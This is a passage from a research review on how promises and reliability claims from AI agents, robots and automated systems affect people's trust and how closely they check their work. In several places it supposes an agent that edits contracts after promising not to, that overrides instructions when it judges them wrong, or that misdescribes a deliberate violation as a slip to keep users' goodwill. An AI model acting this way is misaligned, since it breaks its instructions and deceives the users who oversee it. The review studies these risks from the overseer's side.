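In *Playing Against the Machine*, Anwar and Georgalos (2026) had 234 people at two British universities play seven repeated prisoner's dilemmas, most of them against a chatbot running GPT-5.2. In each round both players chose at the same time whether to cooperate. Each earned 30 points if both cooperated and 17 if both defected. If only one defected, the defector earned 37 and the other player nothing. After every round there was an 80 per cent chance of another. One group could not chat with the AI, another chatted with it before the first round of each game, and a third before every round. A fourth group chatted with another person before every round.

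Without chat, participants cooperated in 49 per cent of rounds. A single conversation before play raised this to 84 per cent, and chatting before every round raised it to 85 per cent. Participants who chatted with a human partner before every round cooperated in 76 per cent of rounds. The gap between this and the 85 per cent with an AI partner was borderline significant overall and had mostly disappeared by the last three games.

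The AI cooperated in the first round of almost every game, with or without chat. Among participants, 58 per cent cooperated in the first round without chat, compared with about 92 per cent after talking to the AI. The conversation therefore made people more cooperative towards a partner that was already cooperative. The AI's assurances in this experiment were mostly true, and people who heard them did better than those who did not.

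The experiment cannot show that the promise itself produced this effect. The AI promised to cooperate in 97.5 per cent of the conversations before play, which leaves almost no chats without a promise for comparison. It also threatened to punish defection in 95.5 per cent of the conversations. A participant might have cooperated because she believed the promise, feared the threat, or had heard the AI explain the benefits of mutual cooperation. Some people who defected on the silent AI may have fully trusted it to cooperate and defected to get the 37 points. The group without chat also played at a different university from the chat groups, though Anwar and Georgalos do not expect this to have affected behaviour.

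According to the abstract, human participants kept their promises to cooperate but carried out only about half of their threats. The detailed results, however, count statements by both sides together, and the AI made more than nine tenths of the conditional promises and threats. Players who had said "I'll cooperate if you do" cooperated, when the condition held, in 94 per cent of cases after a chat before play and 98 per cent with chat in every round. Players who had threatened to punish defection carried out the threat in 54 of the 108 cases in which the other player defected. The model therefore kept its promises far more reliably than its threats, and a user who had seen it keep its promises would have been wrong to conclude that it always did what it said.

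Anwar and Georgalos also estimated which strategy best fitted each group's choices. With chat before every round, an estimated 40 per cent or so of people playing against a human copied their partner's previous move, answering a defection with a defection, while none did so against the AI. The most common strategy against the AI, also at about 40 per cent, was to cooperate whatever it did. People may have been less vigilant with the AI and stopped adjusting to its moves. But they had little to adjust to, since only about one round in six followed a defection by either player. In the other rounds, both strategies lead to the same move.

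### When promises become easier to send

In a third version of their trust game, Bogliacino and colleagues let the second player write a message or choose one of five promises generated by ChatGPT. They had selected promises that people often mistook for human writing, and both players knew about this option. A person still made the promise and decided whether to keep it, so the experiment shows what happens when wording a promise takes no effort, as is always the case for an AI agent.

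With the AI option, the share of second players who made a promise rose from 56 to 82 per cent. First players chose In after 57 per cent of these promises, compared with 62 per cent when everyone had to write their own, a difference well within chance. They also thought it somewhat less likely that the promiser would roll, but that difference fell just short of significance (p = 0.058). Overall, 51 per cent chose In with the AI option and 56 per cent without it, a difference that could also be due to chance.

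Second players kept 78 per cent of their promises with the AI option and 79 per cent without it, so their behaviour did not justify the lower trust. The researchers had expected untrustworthy people to favour the ready-made text, but found no sign of this. However, a promise now did less to distinguish second players who rolled from those who took the money. The reported figures imply that, when people wrote their own messages, about 67 per cent of those who rolled had promised to do so, compared with about 35 per cent of those who took the money. With AI promises available, the shares were about 85 and 73 per cent, so the gap shrank from 32 points to 12. Promises remained as reliable as before only because more second players rolled in this version, whether or not they had promised.

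People also became suspicious of silence. With the AI option available, 32 second players sent no message, and only 9 of the 32 first players paired with them chose In, although about two thirds of the silent players rolled. The sample is small, but it suggests that users accustomed to reassurance may take its absence as a warning even when it means little, such as when an agent gives no assurance because it is being careful.

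### A robot that breaks its word

Sebo, Krishnamurthi and Scassellati (2019), in *I Don't Believe You*, had a small humanoid robot called Echo break a promise. Echo played a shooting game on tablets against 82 people, most of them about twenty years old. Players occasionally received a power-up, which they could use to score points or to immobilise their opponent for 15 seconds. Before the third of ten rounds, Echo said, "I promise I won't immobilize you," but it immobilised the human player during that round.

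The robot's action was the same for everyone, but its remarks differed. With half of the participants it cried out that it had hit the wrong button, which made the violation look like incompetence, and with the other half it celebrated, which made the violation look deliberate. After the round it either apologised, adding "It won't happen again", or denied having pressed the button. In the next round, participants received a power-up of their own. They could retaliate by immobilising the robot, but this scored fewer points on average than the alternative.

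After an apparent accident and an apology, 14 per cent of participants immobilised the robot. The figure was 29 per cent after an accident and a denial, 30 per cent after a deliberate violation and an apology, and 60 per cent after a deliberate violation and a denial. By participants' second and third power-ups, whether the violation had seemed deliberate no longer made a detectable difference. On a trust questionnaire scored from 1 to 7, the robot averaged 3.54 after an accident and an apology, compared with 2.73 after an accident and a denial and 2.88 after a deliberate violation and an apology.

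How an agent explains a violation can therefore change people's reactions even when the violation is the same. Suppose an agent edits a contract after promising not to. If its developers train it to keep users' goodwill, it will do better by calling the edit a slip than by admitting that it judged the edit worthwhile. Sebo and colleagues warn that misrepresenting the cause in this way could mislead people about a robot's capabilities and intentions. Users need to know the cause to choose a remedy, because better tools might prevent a slip but won't stop an agent that overrides instructions when it thinks it knows better.

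The experiment cannot isolate the effect of the broken promise, because it had no comparison group that Echo immobilised without first making a promise. Participants mostly agreed that the robot had lied to them, with an average of 5.56 out of 7, and those who agreed more strongly trusted it less. Twenty participants said afterwards that they had promised not to immobilise Echo. Of these, 18 never did, even though Echo had broken its side of the bargain, compared with only about half of the other participants. Sebo and colleagues suggest that people who readily make such promises may be more trusting to begin with.

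### What "it won't happen again" achieves

In Sebo's experiment, both apologies included this sentence but neither denial did, so its separate effect is unknown. Research on people gives some reason to think it helps. Sebo and colleagues cite work by Schweitzer, Hershey and Bradlow (2006) in which an apology restored trust faster when it included a promise of better behaviour.

The timing of a robot's promise seems to affect whether it restores trust. Robinette, Howard and Wagner (2016), in *Timing is Key for Robot Trust Repair*, tested apologies, promises to do better and additional reasons for trust after a robot guide had made a mistake in a simulated office evacuation. Nayyar and Wagner (2018), in *When Should a Robot Apologize*, report that the mistake in that research sharply reduced trust, and that an apology or a promise could restore it, depending strongly on when the robot spoke.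 In their own follow-up, they again found that a delayed attempt worked better than an early one. Attention also seemed to strongly influence whether people followed the robot. A late promise may work better because people still have it in mind when they next decide whether to follow, which would make it more persuasive but no more likely to be true.

Repeated failures are a harder test of promises, because each one shows that the machine did not keep its last promise. Connor Esterwood and Lionel Robert ran several experiments in a virtual warehouse, where a robot fetched boxes and sometimes brought the wrong one. *Robots who goof*, from the University of Michigan School of Information, describes one with 164 participants. After an error, the robot apologised, denied the mistake, explained that it had seen the wrong serial number, or promised, "I'll do better next time and get the right box."

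*Rethinking Trust Repair in Human-Robot Interaction* (Esterwood, 2023) reports that after a robot had made three errors, no promise, apology, explanation or denial had fully restored people's view of its ability or integrity. Promises, apologies and explanations had similar effects, and denials did worst. In another experiment, which measured trust after each error, the statements made a significant difference only after the second error. Promises were the only statements whose effectiveness depended on whether the person had a positive attitude towards robots.

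These experiments offer the closest comparison between a broken promise and a failed apology. A robot that promises to get the right box and then brings another wrong one has broken its word, while a robot that only said "I'm sorry I got the wrong box" has not. The two ended up about equally trusted, though the promising robot should have been trusted less if people punished the broken promise separately. The comparison is indirect, since a promise might restore more trust at first and then lose more at the next error, and a single rating at the end would miss both changes. People may also have heard "I'll do better next time" as a courtesy and never relied on it. It is therefore plausible but unproven that a broken promise reduces trust in a machine more than an equally bad failure with no promise.

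Studies that combine several kinds of repair do not settle whether a promise restores trust. In Guo (2026), *Comparing Trust Development in Human and Robot Collaboration*, participants built block structures under the guidance of a person or a robot. The guide made a mistake, then offered an apology, an explanation and a promise together. Trust in the robot returned to its original level, while trust in the person fell further and did not fully recover. The study had no group in which the guide offered nothing after the mistake, so trust in the robot might have recovered anyway.

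An explanation may help more than a bare promise, but slowly. In *When Robots Say No* (Webb, Huang and colleagues, 2025), 38 people played a firefighting game with a robot teammate that at one point refused to come when called. The robot told half of them only that it was busy, and told the others that it first had to help someone leave the building. Trust fell in both groups from about 8 to between 4 and 5 on a ten-point scale. By the end, it had recovered to 7.9 among those who had heard the reason and 6.2 among the rest. The robot had not promised to come, so this was a refusal rather than a broken promise. The experiment detected no immediate effect of the explanation on trust, so measuring trust only right after the refusal would have missed the later difference.

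When an agent that has just broken an assurance tells the user with the forty contracts "it won't happen again," it is giving her another assurance. If the agent says this after every violation, she learns nothing from it. The repair experiments measure how far such words restore trust, but in most of them the experimenters had already scripted the robot's later conduct. The words could not have made the robot more reliable, so restored trust is not necessarily a good outcome.

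### Human-likeness after a failure

If people trust a humanlike machine's promise more, they may also resent its failures more. Drexel University's *An Expressive Robot Has More to Lose When It Makes Mistakes* describes a 2026 experiment in which 50 men talked with Pepper, a humanoid robot controlled by a hidden operator. The robot made eye contact, gestured and nodded when talking with half of them, and said the same things to the others without moving. It made no mistakes in the first two sessions, but in the third it interrupted, made irrelevant remarks and gave illogical reasons for its advice.

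Once the errors began, the robot's influence on the men's decisions fell by more than half. Reported trust fell for both versions, but the loss of trust affected the men's behaviour only with the expressive robot. Errors by the expressive robot, but not the motionless one, also increased activity in brain regions that people use to reason about other minds. The researchers interpret this as a reaction to a breach of social rules, though their account of how brain activity led to behaviour relies on exploratory analyses. The experiment supports the idea that a sociable machine loses more influence when it makes errors, but the robot broke conversational norms rather than promises, so the experiment does not show that the same applies to broken promises.

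In one of Esterwood's experiments, people thought a humanlike robot had less integrity than a machinelike one when both made the same promise, apology or denial. They also thought the humanlike robot's promises showed less goodwill. This conflicts with the pattern Cominelli and colleagues reported, although their participants heard the promise before anything had gone wrong. A humanlike manner might make a first promise more convincing but a promise after a mistake less convincing. No experiment has yet tested this by following the same people through both stages.

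### Choosing to trust without being able to check

In the trust game, the first player decides whether to give the second player power over the outcome, much as a user decides whether to let an agent open the contracts at all. A user also has to decide how closely to watch the agent once it has started, but the game doesn't include that decision because the first player cannot inspect anything.

Suppose that after choosing In, the first player could pay $1 to learn whether the second player was going to roll, and could switch back to Out if not. If *q* is the chance of a roll, choosing In is worth 10*q* dollars on average without inspection and 10*q* + 5(1 − *q*) − 1 dollars with it. Inspecting is better than trusting blindly when *q* is below 80 per cent, and better than staying out when *q* is above 20 per cent.

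In the experiment by Bogliacino and colleagues, 46 per cent of second players rolled when they could send no messages, and 79 per cent of those who wrote a promise rolled. A first player who knew these figures would choose Out without messages and In after a promise, because the figures lie on either side of the break-even point of 50 per cent. An experimenter would rightly record that she trusted the second player because of the promise. If she could inspect for $1, however, she should choose In and inspect in both cases, so the promise would not affect her decision to check.

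The other games also differ from monitoring in that they reveal the partner's conduct automatically. In the prisoner's dilemma, both players see each other's moves after every round, at no cost. Echo's victims were bound to notice that their spaceship had stopped. An agent's violation may stay hidden until somebody looks for it.

The warehouse experiments came closest to measuring how carefully people check after a promise, because the participant's job was to compare the serial number on each box with the one on a display. The time people spent on each comparison or the number of wrong boxes they let through could have shown whether the promise "I'll do better next time" made them less careful. However, Esterwood's main measures were questionnaires about trust and trustworthiness.

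## Experiments on telling operators how reliable an automated system is

Someone who supervises an automated system can usually check what it is doing, whereas the first player in the trust games could not inspect what the second player was going to do. Researchers have measured how often people check a system, and how many failures they catch, after being told different things about it. Most of these experiments come from aviation, military surveillance and driving. The statements concern how often a machine is right, whereas an agent's assurance concerns whether it will do as it was told.

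### Monitoring falls without any assurance

People begin to miss a system's failures after using it for a while, even if nobody has vouched for it. *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) showed this with 40 people in a simple flight simulation. Participants had to keep a drifting target centred with a joystick, pump fuel between tanks to hold two of them at a set level, and watch four gauges for out-of-range readings, all at the same time. A computer corrected most of the gauge faults, and participants had to catch the ones it missed.

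*Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992) describes what appears to be the first of the two experiments, which had 24 participants. Sixteen faults occurred in every ten-minute block. In one group the computer's reliability stayed constant. It caught 14 of the 16 faults in every block for half of these people and 9 for the other half. In the other group, reliability switched between these two levels every ten minutes. The groups' detection rates did not differ significantly in the first block but did in all eleven that followed. After the fourth block, people whose computer varied in reliability were catching more than 80 per cent of the faults it missed, while detection in the constant group stayed low. The experimenters switched the automation off for the last 20 minutes, and the constant group improved but still did not catch up.

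Within the constant group, the quality of the automation made no significant difference to how closely people monitored it, which surprised the researchers. People whose computer missed 7 faults in 16 seem to have been about as inattentive as people whose computer missed 2, although the subgroups were too small to rule out a moderate difference. The proposed explanation is that people form a fixed idea of a system when they first use it, and have no reason to revise it if the system always behaves the same way. Users could therefore become inattentive even with an agent whose record is mediocre, if that record is steady and they have other work to do.

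The experimenters had also told all participants that the automation was not completely reliable and that they had to supervise it, but that they should concentrate on the other two tasks. Detection was still poor in the constant group. Because everyone heard the warning, the experiment does not show how much worse detection would have been without it. According to *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, practice does not eliminate complacency, and neither training nor instructions prevent automation bias, a related tendency to follow a decision aid's wrong advice or to miss problems it fails to flag.

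The display included something like a false assurance, a green "OK" light above the gauges that stayed on unless the computer detected a fault. The light was therefore on during every fault the computer missed. If the participant missed the fault too, the simulation reset the gauge after ten seconds, and the participant might never learn about it. There was no version without the light, so its effect on watchfulness is unknown.

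A test of an agent's assurance therefore needs a comparison group that uses the same agent for the same length of time without hearing the assurance. Suppose users compare the files after 90 per cent of their first reviews and 40 per cent of their twentieth, and the agent says "I won't change anything" every time. Without a comparison group, researchers could easily blame the assurance for a decline that would have happened anyway.

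### A false statement of reliability

*The Effect of Incorrect Reliability Information on Expectations*, by Barg-Walkow and Rogers, came closest to testing a false assurance. In two experiments, one lasting two days and the other four days, participants did two tasks at once and had an automated aid that was right 75 per cent of the time. The researchers told some participants the true figure, some that it was 90 per cent and some that it was 60 per cent.

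Before using the aid, people expected it to be as reliable as they had been told. After the first day, the estimates of those told 90 per cent no longer differed detectably from the aid's true reliability. Those told 60 per cent continued to underrate the aid until the end of each experiment. The statements made little difference to how much people used the aid, and use generally stayed level or rose with experience in every group. Barg-Walkow and Rogers conclude that incorrect statements of reliability do not appear to affect use.

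An earlier report from the same university, *Understanding Technology Acceptance* (Mayer, Rogers and Fisk, 2009), did find an effect on behaviour. Younger and older adults ran a simulated warehouse, receiving packages and dispatching trucks with the help of an imperfect alerting system. Small differences in how the experimenters described the system changed what participants expected of it and how much they depended on it. The effect lasted through some of the system's failures and successes, then disappeared. By then, participants were judging the system by the errors they had seen when it raised an alarm.

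These results fit together if a description matters mainly at the start, because comparisons over whole days would largely hide a short-lived effect. This explanation is a guess, since the two experiments also differed in other ways. Even a short-lived effect could matter for the user with the forty contracts, who may hand over the signed originals on the first day, before she has seen the agent do anything.

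The user's experience would also correct a false statement much more slowly. An aid that errs one time in four soon provides plenty of evidence against a claim of 90 per cent reliability, but an agent that alters a contract in 8 per cent of reviews provides little, and only to people who look. A user who compares the files after one review in ten, and catches 90 per cent of violations when she does, will catch one about every 140 reviews. The single day that participants needed therefore doesn't indicate how long an agent's false assurance would last.

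The people who underrated the aid did not use it very differently from the others. So although the low figure had a lasting effect, a developer who exaggerates the risk to make users cautious might give them a false belief without improving their habits.

### Learning reliability from a description or from use

When an automated system's reliability changes, people are slow to adjust their estimates of it. Hutchinson and colleagues (2022) had students classify ships with automated advice that was right either 90 or 60 per cent of the time for the first 40 decisions, then, with no announcement, 75 per cent of the time for the next 80. After every decision, the students saw whether the advice had been correct and estimated the chance that the next piece would be. Their estimates moved slowly towards the true figure but did not fully reach it, and the latest result influenced them heavily. Users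 of an AI agent face the same problem when its developer replaces the underlying model without telling them.

Holland and Neyedli (2025) found even less adjustment in *The Influence of Performance Feedback on Trust and Self-Confidence*. They asked 80 people to judge whether images contained more orange or more blue, and gave them advice that either improved from 50 to 100 per cent correct over 300 trials or declined from 100 to 50. Although participants saw the right answer after every trial, their reported trust stayed roughly level in both groups. Trust was higher throughout in the group that started with perfect advice, but the statistical test seems to treat each block of trials as a separate observation, which would overstate the evidence for that difference.

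Holland and Neyedli interpret these results as complacency, because people's accuracy rose and fell with the quality of the advice but their trust did not. That inference is weak because anyone who followed the advice even part of the time would do better when it was better. The images were split 51 to 49, so following the advice was sensible while it was mostly right. The experiment also did not record how carefully people looked at the images before accepting an answer. The results need not conflict with those of Hutchinson and colleagues, who asked for a probability. A person can change her estimate of how likely the next answer is to be right and still give the same rating to "I can trust the automated system".

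People may treat a stated reliability figure for an agent differently from an equal rate they have observed, which psychologists call the description-experience gap. Chen, Xiong and colleagues designed a test of this gap with phishing warnings in *The description-experience gap in the effect of warning reliability on user trust*. Some participants learn how often the warnings are right by receiving them, and others learn it from a description. The researchers compare how trustworthy participants find the warnings, whether they heed them, and how good their decisions are. Their conference abstract reports no results.

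Chance alone could produce such a gap for agents. If 8 per cent of an agent's reviews contain a violation, 43 per cent of users who check ten reviews will find none. A user who has read the violation rate knows that the agent still commits violations, provided she believes the figure after seeing ten clean reviews.

### Which probability to state

There are several easily confused ways to state how reliable a system is. *Not all information is equal* (Du, Huang and Yang, 2019) gives the example of an airport scanner that raises the alarm for 95 per cent of bags with a threat and stays silent for 95 per cent of bags without one. If 1 bag in 100 contains a threat, only about 16 per cent of alarms are correct, because there are so many more harmless bags that false alarms outnumber correct ones. The officer needs to know the 16 per cent figure, but has to use Bayes' rule to work it out from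 the 95 per cent figures.

Du and colleagues tested how people respond to different measures of a detector's reliability. Sixty students kept a drifting circle centred on a screen while a detector searched drone photographs for a person. To check the detector, they had to leave the tracking screen and look at the photographs. Each student worked with a less reliable detector, correct in 74 per cent of trials, and a more reliable one, correct in 90 per cent. One group heard these overall figures. Another heard hit rates, meaning how often the detector responded correctly to photographs with and without a person (87 and 69 per cent for the less reliable one). A third heard predictive values, meaning how often the detector was correct when it raised an alarm and when it stayed silent (54 and 92 per cent for the less reliable one). All the figures were true. The table gives the share of silent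 trials in which students did not look at the photographs, and their average score per trial, out of 15, across both tasks.

| What students heard | Did not look, less reliable detector | Did not look, more reliable detector | Score, less reliable detector | Score, more reliable detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictive values | 84% | 91% | 10.97 | 12.22 |
| Overall figure | 47% | 80% | 10.58 | 12.15 |
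| Hit rates | 38% | 60% | 9.93 | 11.38 |

This is unusually direct evidence that a statement about reliability can change how people monitor a system. It also shows that less monitoring can be better. Students who heard hit rates spent time checking for threats when the system gave no alert, even though the lack of an alert was nearly always correct. They did worse at tracking and no better at detecting threats. Reported trust did not differ significantly between the groups, although their monitoring did.

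Du and colleagues consider the first group's behaviour close to ideal because it left 84 per cent of silent trials unchecked when 92 per cent of silences were correct. But students could not tell which silent trials contained a threat. Every silent trial had the same 8 per cent chance of one, so under the checking rule they should have looked either every time or never. Finding a missed threat was worth at most 5 points, so a look was worth at most about 0.4 points on average. If looking lowered the tracking score by more than that, the best policy was never to look.

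The kind of information students received made no significant difference to how often they checked alarms. They checked most of the less reliable detector's alarms regardless, and some said they found the tracking task boring and preferred looking at the photographs. How often people check depends partly on how unpleasant checking is, and reading through forty contracts for changes is probably less appealing than looking for a person in four photographs.

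The developer of the more informative agent in the contract example could truthfully announce that the agent withholds its assurance before 80 per cent of violations. That is a kind of hit rate, which the user cannot compare with her break-even point of 2.2 per cent. She needs the chance of a violation once the agent has given its assurance, which was 1.8 per cent.

Du and colleagues' experiment had no group that received no reliability information, so it compares kinds of information only with one another. They describe an earlier study by Bagheri and Jamieson (2004) that used the same three flight tasks as the complacency experiment. Bagheri and Jamieson told participants that the gauge automation would catch slightly under 100 per cent or slightly above 50 per cent of faults. These participants showed no sign of more suitable trust or better performance than people in a previous study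 who had heard no figures. This may be because the figures were hit rates, but comparisons between separate studies are unreliable.

*Navigating Imperfect Automation* (Schuler, 2024) compared people who were told how likely an aid was to be correct with people who had to learn this from feedback. The informed group adjusted its behaviour only slightly faster. The dissertation also includes a meta-analysis of how people respond to aids of different quality. The more often an aid's alarms and silences were correct, the more often people accepted them without checking. Checking seemed to respond more strongly to errors in the silences than to errors in the alarms, with regression coefficients of −0.90 and −0.52, but the difference was not significant (p = 0.08). People therefore adapt their checking to an aid's actual performance, at least in laboratory tasks where failures are common and feedback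 follows every trial, and telling them the aid's reliability adds little in those conditions.

### Names and introductions for driver-assistance systems

Carmakers usually describe their systems in words and pictures and want to make them attractive, so their descriptions resemble an agent's assurances more than laboratory percentages do. The best-known dispute concerns Tesla's "Autopilot", which steers and controls speed but requires the driver to keep paying attention. In surveys by Nees (2018) and Teoh (2020), people associated that name with more automation than the names of comparable systems, and were more likely to think it safe to do other things while using it.

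*Impact of Information on Consumer Understanding of a Partially Automated Driving System* (Singer and Jenness, 2020) tested such effects on the road, using two invented names for one system, Cadillac's Super Cruise. Half of the 90 drivers learned about "DriveAssist" from material that stressed its limits and the driver's responsibility, while the rest learned about "AutonoDrive" from material that stressed what it could do. Both versions contained the same basic safety information and nothing false. The AutonoDrive guide showed a smiling driver with her hands behind her head, and the narrator of its video read the limitations quickly and in a flat voice.

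After this introduction, 88 of the 90 drivers correctly answered that they had to watch the road and be ready to take over at any moment. Yet in all eight situations on the questionnaire, such as a deer walking towards the lane, the AutonoDrive group was significantly more confident than the DriveAssist group that the car would avoid a collision by itself. The AutonoDrive group was also more willing to eat or talk on the phone while driving. On the first stretch of motorway, they kept both hands off the wheel 81 per cent of the time, compared with 61 per cent for the DriveAssist group.

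Users can evidently state correctly that they must supervise a system and still overestimate it because of the tone in which it was introduced. Asking people whether they know they must check an agent's work would therefore not reveal whether they overestimate the agent. In the AutonoDrive group, 42 per cent of drivers thought the name made the system sound more capable than it was.

After a drive of about 31 miles, the groups' expectations about collisions differed significantly in only three of the eight situations. The gap had narrowed because the DriveAssist drivers had become more confident in five of the eight, while the AutonoDrive drivers' unrealistic answers had not changed significantly. The share of DriveAssist drivers who wrongly expected the car to slow down for a tight curve rose from 27 to 62 per cent. The AutonoDrive group became more confident that the system could handle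 heavy snow, although the drives took place between August and October. A smooth drive seems to have raised drivers' confidence in general, even about conditions they had not encountered.

The experiment cannot separate the effect of the name from the effects of the wording, pictures and tone, which changed with it. Letting go of the wheel is also not necessarily neglect, since the system allows it. A camera followed each driver's face and eyes and raised an alert if they looked away for several seconds, so the car enforced a minimum of monitoring. A researcher also sat in the passenger seat. When the car unexpectedly returned control, 23 per cent of the AutonoDrive group took more than five seconds to take the wheel, against 6 per cent of the DriveAssist group. However, the main analysis used a four-second threshold and found no significant effect of the branding (p = 0.22).

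How people learned about the system had a clearer effect on that response. Some drivers had read a guide or watched a video, while others had sat beside a researcher who demonstrated the system for three miles in each direction. Those who had seen the demonstration were least likely to take the wheel within four seconds. They also kept their feet away from the pedals 79 per cent of the time, compared with 58 per cent after the guide and 49 per cent after the video. Seeing a system demonstrated in person may relax people more than reading about it.

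Körber and colleagues (2018) measured attention more directly in a simulator study that Singer and Jenness describe. They introduced people to a more automated car in a way meant either to raise or to lower their trust. People given the trust-raising introduction spent more time looking at another task and were less likely to intervene when the car did something of doubtful safety. They also reacted more slowly when the car handed back control in an emergency, and were more likely to crash. Of the driving studies described here, this one comes closest to showing that words can reduce monitoring and that the reduction can do harm. But because it compared a trust-raising introduction with a trust-lowering one, the difference could mean that the first made people less careful, that the second made them more careful, or both.

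Overstating a system's reliability can reduce users' trust over a longer period. In a six-week simulator study by Beggiato and Krems (2013), which Singer and Jenness also summarise, 51 people each read one of three descriptions of an automatic cruise control. One was accurate, one left out the system's problems, and one added problems it did not have. Over three drives, trust rose in the groups that read the accurate and overly negative descriptions. It fell in the group whose description left out the problems, and that group ended with the lowest trust.

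Accurate warnings may also wear off. Beggiato and others (2015) followed 15 drivers over ten trips and found that they tended to forget limitations they had learned about in training but did not encounter on the road. This seems to conflict with the lasting effect of the 60 per cent figure in Barg-Walkow and Rogers's experiments. One possible reason is that people using an aid that is wrong one time in four are regularly reminded of its faults, while a driver who never encounters a particular limitation has no such reminder. Users of an AI agent are more like that driver if the agent's violations are rare or go unnoticed.

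### From accuracy to obedience

In these studies, experimenters and carmakers mostly described the system at the beginning, and users' experience then had time to outweigh the description. Du and colleagues kept their figures on the screen throughout, but those figures were true. An agent makes its own assurances and can repeat one, such as "I won't change anything", at the start of every task. The repetition might preserve the initial effect, or users might stop reading it. These experiments can't show which would happen, because none repeated a false statement while evidence against it accumulated.

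Unlike a stated reliability of 90 per cent, the assurance also allows for no failures. A user who finds an altered contract should therefore stop believing the assurance faster than participants stopped believing an inflated percentage. But if users don't check, they have only the assurance, which is a stronger claim than any percentage below 100.

Obedience is also harder to sum up in one figure than the accuracy of the detector in Du's experiment. That detector missed threats at a fixed rate regardless of what the operator had asked for, whereas an agent's violations may depend on whether the task contains a reason to disobey. Suppose that one folder in ten contains misspelt company names, and that the agent edits a contract in 80 per cent of those folders and in none of the others. Its violation rate is 8 per cent, as before, and a user who knows only this average should check every review,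 at a cost of about £14 each, including the violations that slip through. If she knew which folders contained the misspellings, she would check only those, and the cost would fall to about £5 per review.

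## Experiments on what makes people check AI assistants and agents

Experiments with AI assistants and agents are closer to the situation of the user with the forty contracts than the cockpit and driving studies are, because participants hand over a whole piece of work and then decide how closely to check it. These experiments have varied whether the work was correct, what warnings came with it, how much say people had over the agent's plan, and how friendly the system sounded, but none varied whether the agent promised to follow its instructions.

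### Checks that miss the error

In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people with at least basic Python skills completed six short tasks with a coding agent, in two rounds of three. In each round, the agent wrote correct code for one task, code with an obvious defect for another, and code with a silent defect for the third. Automatic tests caught the obvious defects but missed the silent ones. Participants had to pass these tests before handing in their work, and the instructions warned them that the tests covered only basic functions.

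In one task, the agent had to add up gym members' charges, but its code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. In another, it merged two classes in the same room when one began exactly as the other ended. In both, the agent departed from the user's request, much as it would by editing a contract, but it had given no assurance that it would comply.

Participants found and fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects. Nine of the 12 people who encountered the refund defect fixed it, but only 1 of the 12 who encountered the merged-classes defect did. In 65 of the 71 tasks, people did more than the compulsory tests, such as running the code on an example or asking the agent to check it, so neglect was rarely the reason for a missed defect. The table shows how far participants got.

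| Stage reached | First round (36 tasks) | Second round (35 tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| Checked beyond the compulsory tests | 33 | 32 |
| Examined a risk specific to the task | 18 | 22 |
| Produced evidence that exposed the defect | 15 | 20 |
| Recognised the defect | 11 | 19 |
| Fixed the defect | 10 | 18 |

Two of the fixes in the last row came from people who had skipped some of the earlier stages. In five tasks, participants had evidence of the defect but did not realise what it meant. Others only reran the example they had been given, or had the same agent write the tests, a loss of independence that Shi and DiFranzo warn about.

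The share of defects fixed rose from 27.8 per cent in the first round to 51.4 per cent in the second. People checked no more often, but their checks were better targeted. They had already seen the results of their first three tasks, and one said this suggested "there might be a trap in the questions". Some of the improvement may therefore have come from participants realising that the experiment contained hidden errors, which would not help a user at work.

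Participants' confidence barely indicated whether they had fixed a defect. They rated their confidence 4 or 5 out of 5 for 34 (79 per cent) of the 43 silent defects they failed to fix. In the first round, average confidence was 4.30 when people had fixed the defect and 4.12 when they had not. Beginners fixed 17 per cent of silent defects and advanced programmers fixed 57 per cent, but experience with AI agents made no detectable difference.

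Participants' ratings of how thoroughly they had checked were more informative. Sixteen participants fixed one silent defect and missed the other, and they rated themselves an average of 0.93 points more thorough, on a five-point scale, in the task where they succeeded. However, they gave these ratings afterwards, so finding the bug may have made them feel more thorough. Successful tasks also took longer, an average of 10.8 minutes compared with 5.8, but that includes repair time.

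All this concerns *d*, the probability in the checking rule that a check catches a violation in time. Suppose the user with the forty contracts reads them by eye and would notice 40 per cent of alterations instead of the 90 per cent assumed earlier. A check that costs £10 then saves her £16 on average instead of £36. Finding nothing is also weaker evidence that there was no violation. If 8 per cent of reviews contain a violation, a clean result lowers the chance to about 5 per cent with the weaker check and to just under 1 per cent with the stronger one. If she mistakes the weaker check for the stronger one, she will underestimate the chance that she has missed a violation.

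An edited contract should be easier to find than a silent defect, because comparing the files shows every edit and the user doesn't have to guess where to look. The coding experiment is a better model for assurances that a simple comparison can't test, such as "I won't change how the program behaves".

### Trust that does not follow the quality of the work

People also have trouble judging an agent by its plan. In *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025), 248 people used an agent for six simulated everyday tasks, such as paying a credit card bill or booking a flight. The agent ran on GPT-3.5-turbo, a model now several generations old, and wrote a step-by-step plan for each task before carrying it out. Three of the six plans contained flaws. About half of the participants could edit the plans. In both that group and the rest, about half could approve or correct every action as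 the agent worked. Participants said whether they trusted each plan to produce a correct outcome.

Among people who could not edit the plans, 79 to 97 per cent trusted each flawed plan and 81 to 97 per cent trusted each correct one. Their trust had almost no resolution, in Lee and See's terms, because it barely differed between flawed and correct plans.

These figures slightly overstate the mistake, because He and colleagues classed a plan as flawed by its quality, not its result. The flawed plan for the credit card bill still led to the right result in more than 70 per cent of these people's attempts, so trusting it was not foolish. The clearest case of misplaced trust is a task with two currency exchanges. The plan put both into a single step, but the agent could take only one action per step, so it always missed one unless somebody changed the plan. Of the people who could neither edit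 the plan nor intervene, 89 per cent trusted it. After the agent carried it out and failed, 52 per cent still trusted the result.

Giving people more control did not make their trust more accurate. Those who could edit the plans got the currency task right in 10 to 13 per cent of cases instead of none, but they also damaged plans that had been correct. Intervening during the work helped most in a task about a trip to Japan, where the plan was sound but the agent tended to choose an itinerary that conflicted with the request. Among people who could not edit the plan, being able to correct or reject each action raised the share of right results from 6 to 23 per cent, which still left more than three quarters of the trips wrong. A user who has read and approved a sound plan for the contracts would therefore still need to check what the agent did.

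*The Decision to Verify* (Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne, 2026) found a similar pattern in people's behaviour, with no detectable difference in how often they looked things up when a chatbot was right and when it was wrong. In the experiment, 199 people answered six multiple-choice factual questions with a chatbot that suggested wrong answers to half the questions. Participants could look anything up, and a browser extension recorded which pages they visited. Eighty-two consulted an ordinary website for every question, and 63 did so for none.

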